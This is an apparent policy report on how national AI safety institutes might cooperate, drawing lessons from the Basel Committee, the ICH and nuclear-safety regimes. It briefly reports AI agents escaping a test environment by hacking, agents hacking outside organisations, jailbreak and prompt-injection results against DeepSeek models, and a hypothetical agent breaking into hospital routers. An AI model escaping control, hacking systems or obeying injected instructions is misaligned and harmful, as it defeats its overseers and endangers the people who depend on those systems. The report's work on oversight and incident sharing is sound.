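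In November two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director, as one had lasted only days in April and the next had resigned after a few months. ABC News, which carried the story, reports that critics fear the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but a foreign institute would find it harder to rely on the centre's results if it suspected political editing.

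There would also be fewer results to examine. By June the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to several people familiar with the matter, as relayed in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). The centre had not resumed publishing them by November. Information about the government's voluntary testing framework is also hard to obtain. The group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages in September, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

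A security mandate also helps with testing. Defence scientists know which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest, and intelligence agencies know how real attackers work. Governments also have older channels for sharing such knowledge. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with New Zealand, which is not in the Network. These four Network members could exchange classified test results through the alliance, but Kenya, Singapore and the EU would not receive them on the same terms. Competition may therefore narrow the group that cooperates without ending cooperation.

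### Why a test result can be a secret

If a drug agency discovers that a medicine damages the liver, it can warn everyone, because the warning protects patients and gives an enemy little of use. An AI institute can't always share its findings so widely, because a successful test may produce a working method of causing harm.

Suppose that during a test, an AI agent breaks into a copy of a router that many hospitals use. Until the manufacturer repairs the flaw, anyone with the transcript could follow it to attack those hospitals. Even a one-line summary that names the router would show attackers where to look. An intelligence agency might also prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it. Governments faced that choice long before AI, but they would face it far more often if a model found hundreds of flaws.

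Biology tests pose a different problem because a good set of questions brings together what experts know about where an attacker is likely to get stuck. An institute could publish a model's score and keep the questions secret, but then no other institute could repeat the test.

The most serious case so far became public on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government before the announcement. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

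Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the United States, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). So Britain learned of the weaknesses from the American government through its security agency, although the companies had found them by testing models, which is AISI's speciality. Every member of the Network has banks, hospitals and ministries that depend on cryptography and may need to replace some of it.

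The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' joint statement announced no pause, though they had restricted access to the findings. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If she is right, secrecy can contain the findings only briefly, and allies who aren't warned will lose that time to prepare.

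Allies do not need the full method to act on a warning. A government can tell others to speed up their move to the newer standards without sharing the mathematics. In 2025 the US nuclear weapons agency similarly gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation was about building a nuclear weapon. The list was written for people without access to the classified knowledge behind it, and Anthropic used it to build a filter. An institute could share sensitive tests in the same way, but its partners would have to trust that the list was complete.

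Secrecy alone does not rule out cooperation. Bank supervisors in different countries tell each other in confidence when a large bank is close to failing, even though a leak could start a run that causes it to fail. They can do this because the law protects what they share and because a foreign supervisor usually wants to avoid the failure as well. By contrast, two intelligence services that learn of the same flaw in a third country's network may want very different outcomes.

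### China's position

China has the strongest developers outside the United States, and many of them release open-weight models, which foreign institutes can test freely. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them. When a common jailbreak was used, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

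These differences are large, and other institutes can download DeepSeek's models to check their results. But CAISI's purpose went beyond safety. It also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and the commerce secretary used the results to declare that America dominates AI and to warn against relying on foreign systems. The FDA sometimes finds serious faults in foreign drug factories, but it does not test foreign medicines to show that American ones are better.

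China has its own testing arrangements, and some are backed by more legal power than AISI has. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if those services can shape opinion. Much of this testing concerns political content, so it would be a poor basis for exchanging results with Britain or Japan. Other Chinese work is closer to what those countries do. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners published tests of Chinese and American models for dangers such as cyberattacks, self-replication and help with biological weapons.

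In February 2025 several Chinese research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign AI institutes. This coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai laboratory, has mainly represented China in international discussions. That July the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. China attended the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and signed its declaration, but was not a founding member of the Network.

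China's absence makes it easier for the Network's members to talk about security, but it weakens any agreement they reach. Members can test a Chinese open-weight model once it is public, but they have no arrangement for access before release. American developers can also argue that a strict common test would slow them down but not Chinese companies.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could act as an "honest broker" on technical questions because its home country is not one of the two AI superpowers. AISI has the necessary skill, but its access to American models depends on the US government's goodwill, and Chinese officials would have good reason to question its neutrality.

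#### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. An earlier attempt under President Biden produced one official meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, and an agreement in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a new dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

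Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

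None of this commits either government to testing models or exchanging results. The incident channel may be the most useful part. A government that sees an unexplained AI agent attacking its power grid needs to know quickly whether the other government sent it or lost control of it, and it could learn this without seeing the model.

### Nuclear safety between rivals

Nuclear energy is the strongest evidence that rivals can cooperate on a strategic technology. In August 1986, four months after the explosion at Chernobyl, a Soviet delegation spent five days in Vienna explaining the accident to foreign experts in unexpected detail. In September, governments adopted a convention on early notice of accidents whose radiation could cross borders. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on civilian reactor safety, and their specialists began working together on problems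 such as fires and reactor vessels made brittle by radiation.

In May 1989, nuclear plant operators from both sides of the Cold War, including companies and state enterprises, founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Its members send engineers to review one another's plants and keep the reports confidential so that the hosts will speak freely. The United States, Russia and China later joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

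This record is impressive but less open than it sounds. In Vienna, the Soviet delegation mostly blamed the operators and played down faults in the reactor. The reactor's control rods could briefly speed up the reaction when operators inserted them to shut it down, a flaw Soviet specialists had known about since 1983. The IAEA's advisory group largely accepted the Soviet account in 1986, but in 1992 it placed much more of the blame on the design.

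The convention also places few demands on its members. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required countries to bring older reactors closer to the standards for new ones. The United States and Russia both opposed it, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Two rivals may find it easier to belong to the same treaty when neither expects it to be much of a burden.

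#### What survived after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 severely tested these arrangements, especially after Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March. Direct work between the American and Russian governments had already shrunk. The United States had cut back nuclear cooperation after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Russia had suspended a research agreement in 2016. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency suspended Russia in May 2022.

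The broader bodies lasted better. Russia remains a member of the IAEA and a party to the convention, whose parties held a review meeting in March 2023, a year into the war. WANO kept both its Russian and its Western members, although Ukraine's operator moved from the Moscow regional centre to the one in Paris. IAEA experts have been at the Zaporizhzhia plant since September 2022. In October 2025, after the plant had gone a month without the outside electricity it needs to cool its fuel, the IAEA helped arrange local ceasefires so that workers could repair the power lines.

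Cooperation therefore survived even a war, but mostly in bodies with a narrow purpose and many members. An arrangement between two governments is easier for either to end, and this could also be true of an incident channel between the United States and China.

#### Could safety be separated from weapons?

An engineer who learns how a foreign plant cools its reactor learns very little about building a bomb. Electricity companies also seldom compete with operators on another continent, so an American company loses no customers when a Russian plant becomes safer. The American company may gain, because an accident anywhere can turn voters against nuclear power everywhere. Italians voted against their country's nuclear programme in 1987, the year after Chernobyl.

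But the separation was never perfect. The Chernobyl reactor's design descended from reactors that made plutonium for Soviet weapons, which helps explain the secrecy about its faults. Governments also created part of the separation themselves, by limiting the convention to civilian power plants on land, which leaves out warheads and submarine reactors, and by letting members withhold information for national-security reasons.

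The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that some safety technologies are easier than others to share with a rival. A country can share a simple idea in a speech or a paper, but sharing a complicated system requires long, hands-on help, which exposes more of the country's own secrets. On this argument, rivals could fairly safely exchange advice on reporting uncertainty in AI tests, but would find it much harder to teach each other how to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities.

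Separating sensitive topics from those that are safe to share would leave less to share in AI. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack directly measures a military capability, and the same model may also write software for a bank. American and Chinese developers compete for customers around the world, and both governments expect better models to strengthen their armed forces. A safer Chinese model might also be more useful, and so a more serious competitor.

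Statistical methods and brief incident notices could still be safe to share. Some tests of whether a model obeys its operators could be too, since neither government wants to lose control of its own systems. But even work on control can overlap with work on weapons. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 by hacking, so a rival would also learn how to attack from a full account of how the company lost control.

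## Did the older networks begin with strong powers and settled methods?

The Network is two years old, while the Basel Committee is over 50 and the ICH is 36, so some of their differences may come from age. When the Basel Committee first met, its chairman could not name a law that made his own institution responsible for supervising banks, and its members did not agree on what bank capital was.

### A bank failure brings supervisors together

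On 26 June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a fairly small private bank that had hidden large losses. They waited until 4 p.m., the end of the German business day, when it was still morning in New York. Other banks had sold Herstatt $620 million worth of European and Asian currencies and were expecting dollars later that day. Instead they became creditors of a bankrupt bank. Trading between the dollar and the German mark nearly stopped for several weeks (Herring 2017, *International Coordination of Financial Supervision*). Nobody knew which banks had lost money, so some had to pay much more to borrow and others could not borrow at all.

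In September 1974 the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten decided to create the Basel Committee, which first met in February 1975. Most of the supervisors had never met their foreign counterparts. They disagreed about how to define capital and even about whether officials should examine banks on site. In several countries, the law forbade them to share banking information across borders.

#### British supervision without a statute

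The committee's first chairman, George Blunden, ran banking supervision at the Bank of England. A month after the first meeting, he explained in *The supervision of the UK banking system* (Blunden, 1975) that the Bank had never formally received the role of supervisor. A 1946 law allowed the Bank to issue directives to banks, but it had never used this power and relied on their consent.

Some firms accepted supervision in return for recognition. The discount houses, for example, which dealt in short-term debt, could borrow from the Bank of England in an emergency. The Bank's officials preferred friendly talks with managers to inspections, and had a support staff of only about 30. They used capital ratios as a guide but would not impose one on every bank.

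AISI also relies on expertise, consent and confidential conversations, but it has less to offer in return. A developer can do without AISI's tests more easily than a discount house could do without emergency loans.

The Bank's system was weakest for firms that could grow without its recognition. Many of these "secondary banks" lent heavily to property companies and got into trouble when the market collapsed in late 1973. The Bank of England's *Supervision of banks and other deposit-taking institutions* acknowledged in 1978 that there had been no overall supervision of firms that took deposits. After the crisis, about 80 firms that the Bank had never supervised agreed to send it regular figures.

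The Banking Act 1979 then made it an offence, with few exceptions, to take deposits without the Bank of England's licence or recognition. According to Hansard's *Secondary banking safeguards*, the Treasury minister Nigel Lawson told Parliament that the Act would put the existing supervision on a statutory basis. In 1987 the Bank's *Supervision and central banking* still described the informal style as a strong influence on its work, which is some evidence that frank conversation can continue after a supervisor gains legal powers.

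Britain was unusual, however. Blunden believed that supervisors in all other countries had a formal mandate, and Switzerland had set minimum capital ratios by law since 1934. Most members of the Basel Committee therefore started with legal powers that the British lacked, whereas most members of the Network lack such powers.

### Fourteen years to a common capital standard

The Basel Committee at first deliberately avoided harmonising its members' systems, according to Blunden's *International co-operation in banking supervision* (1977). Its first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, settled who should supervise a bank's foreign offices. The host country would mainly check whether a foreign branch had enough cash to meet its obligations, and the home country would check whether the whole bank was solvent.

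The committee also considered an international early-warning system for troubled banks, but rejected the idea because it would duplicate national work and conflict with many countries' laws. Members compared their methods instead, and within two years nearly all had reported changing something at home as a result. In 1976 a small banking group centred on the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud collapsed. Supervisors in four countries, who knew one another from Basel, handled the collapse with little effect on the markets.

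In 1978 the committee recommended consolidated supervision, in which the home supervisor judges a bank on its worldwide business. This makes it harder for the bank to move risks to a country with looser rules. The committee had meant to include the principle in the Concordat, but West Germany needed a new law before it could comply. Japan, Britain and Switzerland introduced or extended the practice between 1978 and 1981. Even so, the Bank of England's *Developments in co-operation among banking supervisory authorities* said in 1981 that countries had not fully implemented the Concordat in practice, "and certainly not in law".

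The following year, Italy's Banco Ambrosiano collapsed. Its Luxembourg subsidiary had borrowed more than half a billion dollars from other banks, but Luxembourg did not class the subsidiary as a bank and so did not supervise it. Luxembourg's secrecy laws also kept the Italian authorities from examining it. The committee strengthened the Concordat in 1983, but the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) still escaped effective supervision until it collapsed in 1991.

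The committee was just as cautious about regulating loans to foreign governments. Drach (2020), in *Supervisors against regulation?*, shows that in the years before the debt crisis of the 1980s, it refused to recommend strict rules on the risk of these loans, partly because it lacked good information.

#### From comparing ratios to requiring one

In 1982 Latin American countries began to have trouble repaying their debts, and many large banks turned out to have too little capital to absorb the losses. The next year the US government needed Congress to approve more money for the International Monetary Fund. In return, Congress demanded a review of bank capital rules and asked for other countries to adopt similar rules, so that American banks would not be at a disadvantage.

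In 1984 Paul Volcker, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, proposed to the other central-bank governors that banks hold capital worth at least 5% of their assets. The governors refused, according to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, a history of British, Swiss and American rules. The Basel Committee instead began comparing large banks' capital under several definitions. GAO's *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986) reported that by February 1986 the committee had divided up supervisory responsibilities and recommended consolidation, but that each country still applied its own standards.

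In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced an agreement on how to measure bank capital, without waiting for the Basel Committee. They extended it to Japan later that year. The committee reached a consensus in December, and the G10 central bank governors published the accord in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to reach the 8% minimum.

#### Why did the other countries agree?

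Scholars disagree about what broke the deadlock. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein emphasised American and British leadership and a growing awareness of the risks in banking. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue instead that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters angry about bank bailouts without putting the banks at a disadvantage. An international rule would shift some of the cost to Japanese banks, which operated with much less capital and controlled about an eighth of American banking assets. In their account, other countries agreed only after the United States used its financial market power. The US–British deal implied that foreign banks might have to meet its terms to expand in New York or London.

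The timing supports them. The governors had turned Volcker down in 1984, but the committee agreed within a year of the bilateral deal. The content of the accord is harder to explain by pressure alone. By 1980 a committee of the European Economic Community had designed a ratio that weighted assets by risk at 0%, 20% or 100%, and some of its members also sat on the Basel Committee. Most large banks already had ratios of 7% to 10%, so the accord's 8% minimum was modest. The accord also let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as supplementary capital, which helped the Japanese. Pressure probably explains when the members agreed, but the technical work gave them a method to agree on.

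If Oatley and Nabors are even partly right, a similar agreement on AI might start with a domestic law. The United States pushed for common capital rules because Congress wanted stricter rules for American banks. If Congress made testing compulsory for American developers, those developers would have a reason to want the same rules abroad. Without such a law, the American government has little reason to push for an agreement.

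The EU could also use its market to press for common tests. In 1988 most of the world's largest banks were Japanese, and they wanted to do business in New York and London, much as American developers want to do business in Europe today. But Japan depended on the United States for its defence, whereas today Europe, which controls access to the market, depends on the Americans.

### Drug regulators had powers before they had a network

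The ICH started very differently. Companies first sold the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with severe malformations before companies withdrew it from the main markets in 1961 and 1962. The United States, where the FDA had not approved thalidomide, strengthened its drug law in 1962. From 1965, the European Economic Community required its members to authorise new medicines before they could be sold. Japan also tightened its controls.

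Britain's system for reviewing new medicines was voluntary at first. From 1964 a Committee on Safety of Drugs reviewed them without any legal power, and the industry's trade associations promised that their members would not sell a drug against its advice. Statutory licensing replaced this arrangement in 1971. AI developers let AISI test their models, but they have not publicly made a similar promise to hold back a model if AISI objects.

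By 1990, the regulators that founded the ICH had been approving drugs for decades. Thomas Lönngren, a former head of the European Medicines Agency, traces the idea for the ICH to the EU's efforts to build a single market for medicines in the 1980s. Talks with the United States and Japan took shape at a conference in Paris in 1989, and the ICH began in Brussels in April 1990.

The founders had working methods, but the methods differed. For instance, all three regions required tests of whether a drug harmed unborn animals, but their rules differed on when to dose the mothers and how to follow the offspring. A company might have to repeat a study to satisfy another regulator. Officials also had to reconcile rules on how long to dose animals in toxicity studies, how to show that a drug stays stable in storage, and how to run trials in people.

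Some agreements came quickly. At the first ICH conference in November 1991, regulators agreed that chronic toxicity studies in rodents needed only six months of dosing instead of 12. They didn't agree on a length for other animals until 1998. European rules accepted six months and the FDA usually wanted 12, so regulators compared results from past studies and chose nine months for most drugs.

The ICH issued its first formal guidelines in 1993, three years after its founding. One covered tests for harm to reproduction. Another set common storage conditions for stability tests, including six months at 40°C and 75% humidity to speed up any decay. According to its *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021), the ICH finished nearly 30 guidelines in its first decade, including one on good practice in clinical trials in 1996 and a common format for applications in 2000.

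### The Network at the same age

In the table below, a shared method is an agreed way of examining or testing something, and a common standard is a specific requirement that members commit to applying at home. A peer review is an assessment of one member by others. The numbers in brackets are years after each network's founding.

| | Basel Committee | ICH | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | September 1974 | April 1990 | November 2024 |
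| First shared method | Consolidated supervision, 1978 (4) | Six-month toxicity studies in rodents, 1991 (under 2) | Guidance on automated tests, July 2026 (under 2) |
| First common standard | Capital accord, 1988 (14) | First guidelines, 1993 (3) | None yet |
| First peer review | Reviews of members' capital rules, 2012 (37) | None, but an outside survey of members in 2019 (29) | None yet |

By this measure the Network is not behind. It ran a joint test before its launch, while the Basel Committee took ten years to begin comparing banks' capital. It would also be unfair to criticise the Network for having no peer reviews, since BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* dates that committee's regular reviews to 2012. Even then, some members objected that the reviews were too mechanical, according to ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50*, and banks resisted the extra rules.

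The table does not show how members put their agreements into practice. Several countries changed their laws or reporting rules to adopt consolidated supervision, and drug agencies could refuse an application that ignored an ICH guideline. Most Network members have no similar powers to put the July 2026 guidance into effect.

### Will time remove the differences?

The objection that the comparison is unfair to a young network is right about banking methods, since bank supervisors did useful work for more than a decade without a common definition of capital. It is less convincing about legal powers. The Bank of England gained its powers late, but most other founders of the Basel Committee and all the regulators that founded the ICH had them from the start. AI institutes could still gain powers in a few years if their legislatures chose to grant them.

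Methods may take longer to settle. Drug regulators mostly had to choose between tests that already worked, while AI institutes still have to invent many of theirs. Herring finds a closer parallel in public health, where cooperation against epidemics took nearly a century even though every country wanted to stop them. Governments began by exchanging information and agreeing on how to classify diseases. They could not agree on joint action while they disagreed about what quarantines and other measures would achieve. The Network's work so far resembles those early stages.

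AI models change so quickly that institutes may not be able to build up evidence the way drug regulators did. The ICH could settle on nine months because it had comparable studies of many drugs. If an institute spent years collecting such evidence about models, many of its results would describe models nobody used any more. Progress might slow, for instance if computing power became too expensive, but an institute can't count on that. Bank supervisors could also take longer because their early agreements lasted. The Basel Committee reviewed the Concordat after about six years and found it still sound, though Banco Ambrosiano soon revealed a gap in it.

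Rivalry is even less likely to fade simply because the Network gets older. The United States and Japan were in a trade conflict in 1987, but they were allies, and neither would have gained from a banking collapse. Their commercial rivalry helped produce the accord, because each side wanted its competitors to follow the same rules. Governments see frontier AI as a source of military strength, so a better model can give them more reason to withhold it. A political decision could still ease the rivalry, as one did between the superpowers after Chernobyl.

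The Network also lacks some of the conditions that Herring credits for the Basel Committee's success. Banks from the committee's founding countries did roughly 90% of international banking, while the Network does not include China. The committee could also use the long-established meetings of central-bank governors in Basel. Experts could settle much of its work in private because the subject was obscure, whereas presidents now negotiate over AI.

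#### Is it sensible to wait for a crisis?

Financial regulators have often begun to cooperate only after something went wrong. The Group of Ten governors created the Basel Committee within three months of Herstatt's failure. In February 1995, a trader's hidden losses in Singapore brought down the British bank Barings and threatened the exchanges where it traded. Some securities regulators could not find out whom to call in other countries. That May, officials from 16 countries met in Windsor and agreed on how to work together in an emergency.

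Crises led governments to act, but their measures did little to prevent the next failure. The Concordat was supposed to ensure that no foreign bank escaped supervision. The Basel Committee turned the Concordat's principles into minimum standards only in 1992, after two more collapses over 16 years. These standards let a host country restrict or ban a foreign bank that lacked proper supervision at home.

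Banking could survive learning from disasters because most of the losses were financial and central banks could lend money to stop a panic. Nobody could undo the harm that thalidomide did. A serious AI incident could be just as irreversible, such as one in which someone used a model to help release a dangerous virus. The cause might also be hard to establish, because the attacker would be unlikely to reveal which model they had used.

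A crisis may not lead to cooperation either. In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign users of Fable 5 after learning of a way around its safeguards. When AI agents hacked outside organisations that summer, the EU and the United States each demanded information from developers under their own rules. The Network has not announced a joint investigation or a shared duty to report such incidents. It may still do so, but the central bank governors of 1974 created a new committee in less time than has already passed.

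Officials were more successful when they had prepared before a crisis. European bank supervisors began meeting informally in 1972, two years before Herstatt failed, and first discussed consolidated supervision in that group. The Europeans' work on weighting assets by risk was also available when the United States and Britain pressed other countries to agree on capital standards in 1987. AI institutes could prepare by agreeing now on whom to call after an incident, what evidence to preserve and which tests to run. They could then offer a draft when a crisis made governments willing to act.

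## Which practices can AI institutes borrow despite the differences?

The AI institutes can copy some of the older networks' practices now, without a bank supervisor's powers. Most of these practices fall somewhere between a list of people to call after an incident, which requires only a few willing officials and someone to keep it up to date, and a common capital ratio, which requires a law or regulation in every member country.

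| Practice | Condition | Do AI institutes meet it in late 2026? | Nearest existing attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common software | A free licence and someone to maintain the code | Yes | Inspect, from the British institute |
| Shared test methods | Agreement on what to measure and how | Partly: for automated tests, but not for agents | The Network's guidance of July 2026 |
| Staff exchange | Spare staff and, for sensitive work, security clearance | Some close allies do | UK–Canada partnership, which is still exploring the idea |
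| Incident alerts | Named contacts, an agreed threshold and permission to share | Partly: they could agree on contacts and a threshold now | Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026 |
| Peer review of members | A written standard and access to the member's records | Partly: for tests of open-weight models | None, though the joint testing exercises compared some results |
| Joint assessments | Access to the same model for each institute | Only if the developer agrees | British and American tests of two unreleased models in late 2024 |
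| College of supervisors for one firm | A home supervisor that can examine the whole firm and share what it finds | No, except perhaps for European developers | None |
| Reliance on results | Proof that the other body's work is good enough | Rarely | Informal division of work |
| Minimum standards | A precise text and the power to impose it at home | Only the EU and, more weakly, South Korea | EU AI Act |

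Political support for minimum standards is growing. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). But the call gives institutes no new powers until legislatures act on it.

### Sharing software and staff

Nuclear regulators have shared software for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives foreign partners its programs for simulating reactor accidents. In return, the partners contribute money and report how well the programs match their own experiments.

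The AI Security Institute released Inspect as open-source software in 2024. To build a test, an evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a scoring rule. Inspect then runs the test and logs each message, tool call and score. Another institute can run the same test file and compare the logs. In the Network's pilot, maths scores differed partly because the teams' software extracted answers in different ways, which a shared file would have prevented.

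Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They think it could become the standard tool for public bodies, testing companies and developers if the British government keeps paying for it. Inspect probably spread quickly because institutes can adopt it without a developer's consent. But when institutes share software, one error can distort every institute's results. Institutes could guard against this by occasionally repeating a test with different software, as METR did when it moved to Inspect and found that two models scored lower on it.

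Exchanging staff is harder because the institutes are small, and a visitor may need security clearance and a developer's permission to work on an unreleased model. Britain and Canada are well placed to try it because both belong to the Five Eyes alliance. On 13 October 2026 they renewed their 2024 partnership. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will regularly exchange information on models' capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods, use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, and work on security standards that each country can recognise. They promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

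The agreement gives neither institute a right to see a model. It could still help the Canadian institute, which has no documented model runs in the Network's joint exercises, learn a good deal by working alongside British testers.

### Incident alerts

When a European drug regulator finds a potentially fatal fault in a batch of medicine, it alerts every authority on a standing list, even those in countries that didn't receive the batch. For a less serious fault, it alerts only the countries that received the batch. AI institutes could rarely narrow the list like this, because a developer usually offers the same model in many countries.

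The treaty on nuclear accidents adopted after Chernobyl requires the government responsible to notify the countries at risk immediately, directly or through the IAEA. Each member names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own open day and night. The treaty lists what a notice should contain, and an AI alert could answer similar questions:

| Question | Nuclear notice | Possible AI alert |
|---|---|---|
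| What happened, and where? | Time, place and type of facility | Time, model version, scaffold and the company running it |
| What caused it? | Known or suspected cause, and how the accident may develop | Escape from a test, stolen weights or deliberate misuse, and whether it is still going on |
| What got out? | Type and amount of radioactive material | Copies of the agent, stolen passwords, systems it reached |
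| Where could it go next? | Weather and radiation readings | Connected systems and other customers with the same weakness |
| What should others do? | Protective measures | Passwords to change, signs to look for, updates to install |

The alert would leave out instructions for repeating an attack. It could also carry one of the colour labels that cybersecurity teams use to show how widely a recipient may share a warning.

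Members would still have to agree on which incidents deserve an alert. Mengesha suggests learning from the IAEA's standard incident categories and from the International Health Regulations, which set deadlines for reporting disease outbreaks. The IAEA's scale runs from 1 to 7, but settling on a rating can take time. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4 and raised the rating to 7 a month later. Mengesha expects AI incidents to be harder to classify. For example, a cyberattack could disrupt a laboratory's safety procedures and become a biological danger.

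The health regulations reduce this problem by having governments answer four questions about an event: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making its assessment. An AI version could use similar questions. For the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the answers to the first three would probably have been yes, whether officials called it a cyberattack or a loss of control.

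A government may still stay silent to avoid embarrassment, especially if one of its companies caused the incident. The health regulations therefore let the WHO ask about events it learns of from other sources, and give the government 24 hours to reply. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. China answered on 3 January, after the deadline, but the rule gave the WHO a clear basis for asking. Without passing any laws, the Network's members could similarly promise to answer one another's questions, though confidentiality would limit some answers.

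#### The Paris Call

G7 leaders discussed incident sharing in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. On 9 November, a different group of governments and companies went further and signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting chaired by President Emmanuel Macron. The text, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes rapid alert systems as "essential" but does not set one up. The signatories recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They named no contact points and set no deadlines.

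The signatories were more definite about test results. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools and protocols. They also recognised that the Network can help make methods and results more comparable, but gave it no specific role in alerts.

The list of signatories grew after the first day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, while the Dutch version lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Four of the Network's ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are on the longer list.

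The United States did not sign the declaration, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Google has since signed the Dumfries House Principles, a separate list of ten principles for responsible AI development, according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse).

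The missing American signature is the most serious gap for an alert system, because most frontier developers are American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so they could alert Britain or Japan themselves. But the US government has already asked two of them to temporarily withhold new models from AISI, and it could also ask them to delay a warning.

### Peer review

The Basel Committee reviews whether a member's rules match the agreed standards. Under the committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), the member first assesses itself. Experts from other members then compare its rules with the Basel text line by line, with two people checking each part. If they find a difference, they estimate how much it matters, using data from a sample of banks that together normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets.

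Suppose a country requires too little capital for a type of loan its banks seldom make. The reviewers may find that this hardly affects the banks' capital ratios today, but they also consider whether it could become important within three years. The country can't make up for the weakness by being stricter elsewhere.

The overall grade is compliant, largely compliant, partially non-compliant or non-compliant. Until 2025 the third grade had a harsher-sounding name, "materially non-compliant". The country can comment on the draft report, and a separate team reviews it before the whole committee approves it by consensus. Members who disagree can have their views recorded in a footnote.

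The process takes about a year, and the country can change its rules until roughly three months before publication. This gives officials a good reason to correct faults during the review. The published report lists the corrections and the remaining faults.

The Basel Committee's assessment programme covers jurisdictions with 90% of the world's banking assets, according to its *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*. In late 2025 the Committee graded the UK largely compliant with its standards on stable funding and large exposures, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). The reviews do not cover how well supervisors enforce the rules, so a country could get a good grade and still supervise its banks badly.

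The IAEA's review missions examine the regulator itself. A government invites senior regulators from other countries, who study its self-assessment, interview its staff and watch some of its inspections. After about two weeks they present recommendations, and a later mission usually checks what has changed. EU countries must invite an international review at least every ten years, but reviews are voluntary for most other countries.

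Japan's experience shows what such missions can and can't achieve. In 2007 reviewers concluded that the country's nuclear safety agency was effectively independent of the officials who promoted nuclear power, although both worked under the same ministry. They suggested only that the law could make this clearer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, critics blamed the agency's lack of independence for some of its failures, and Japan replaced it. In 2016 another mission advised the new regulator to seek a more flexible inspection law. Parliament passed one the following year, and the new inspections began in 2020.

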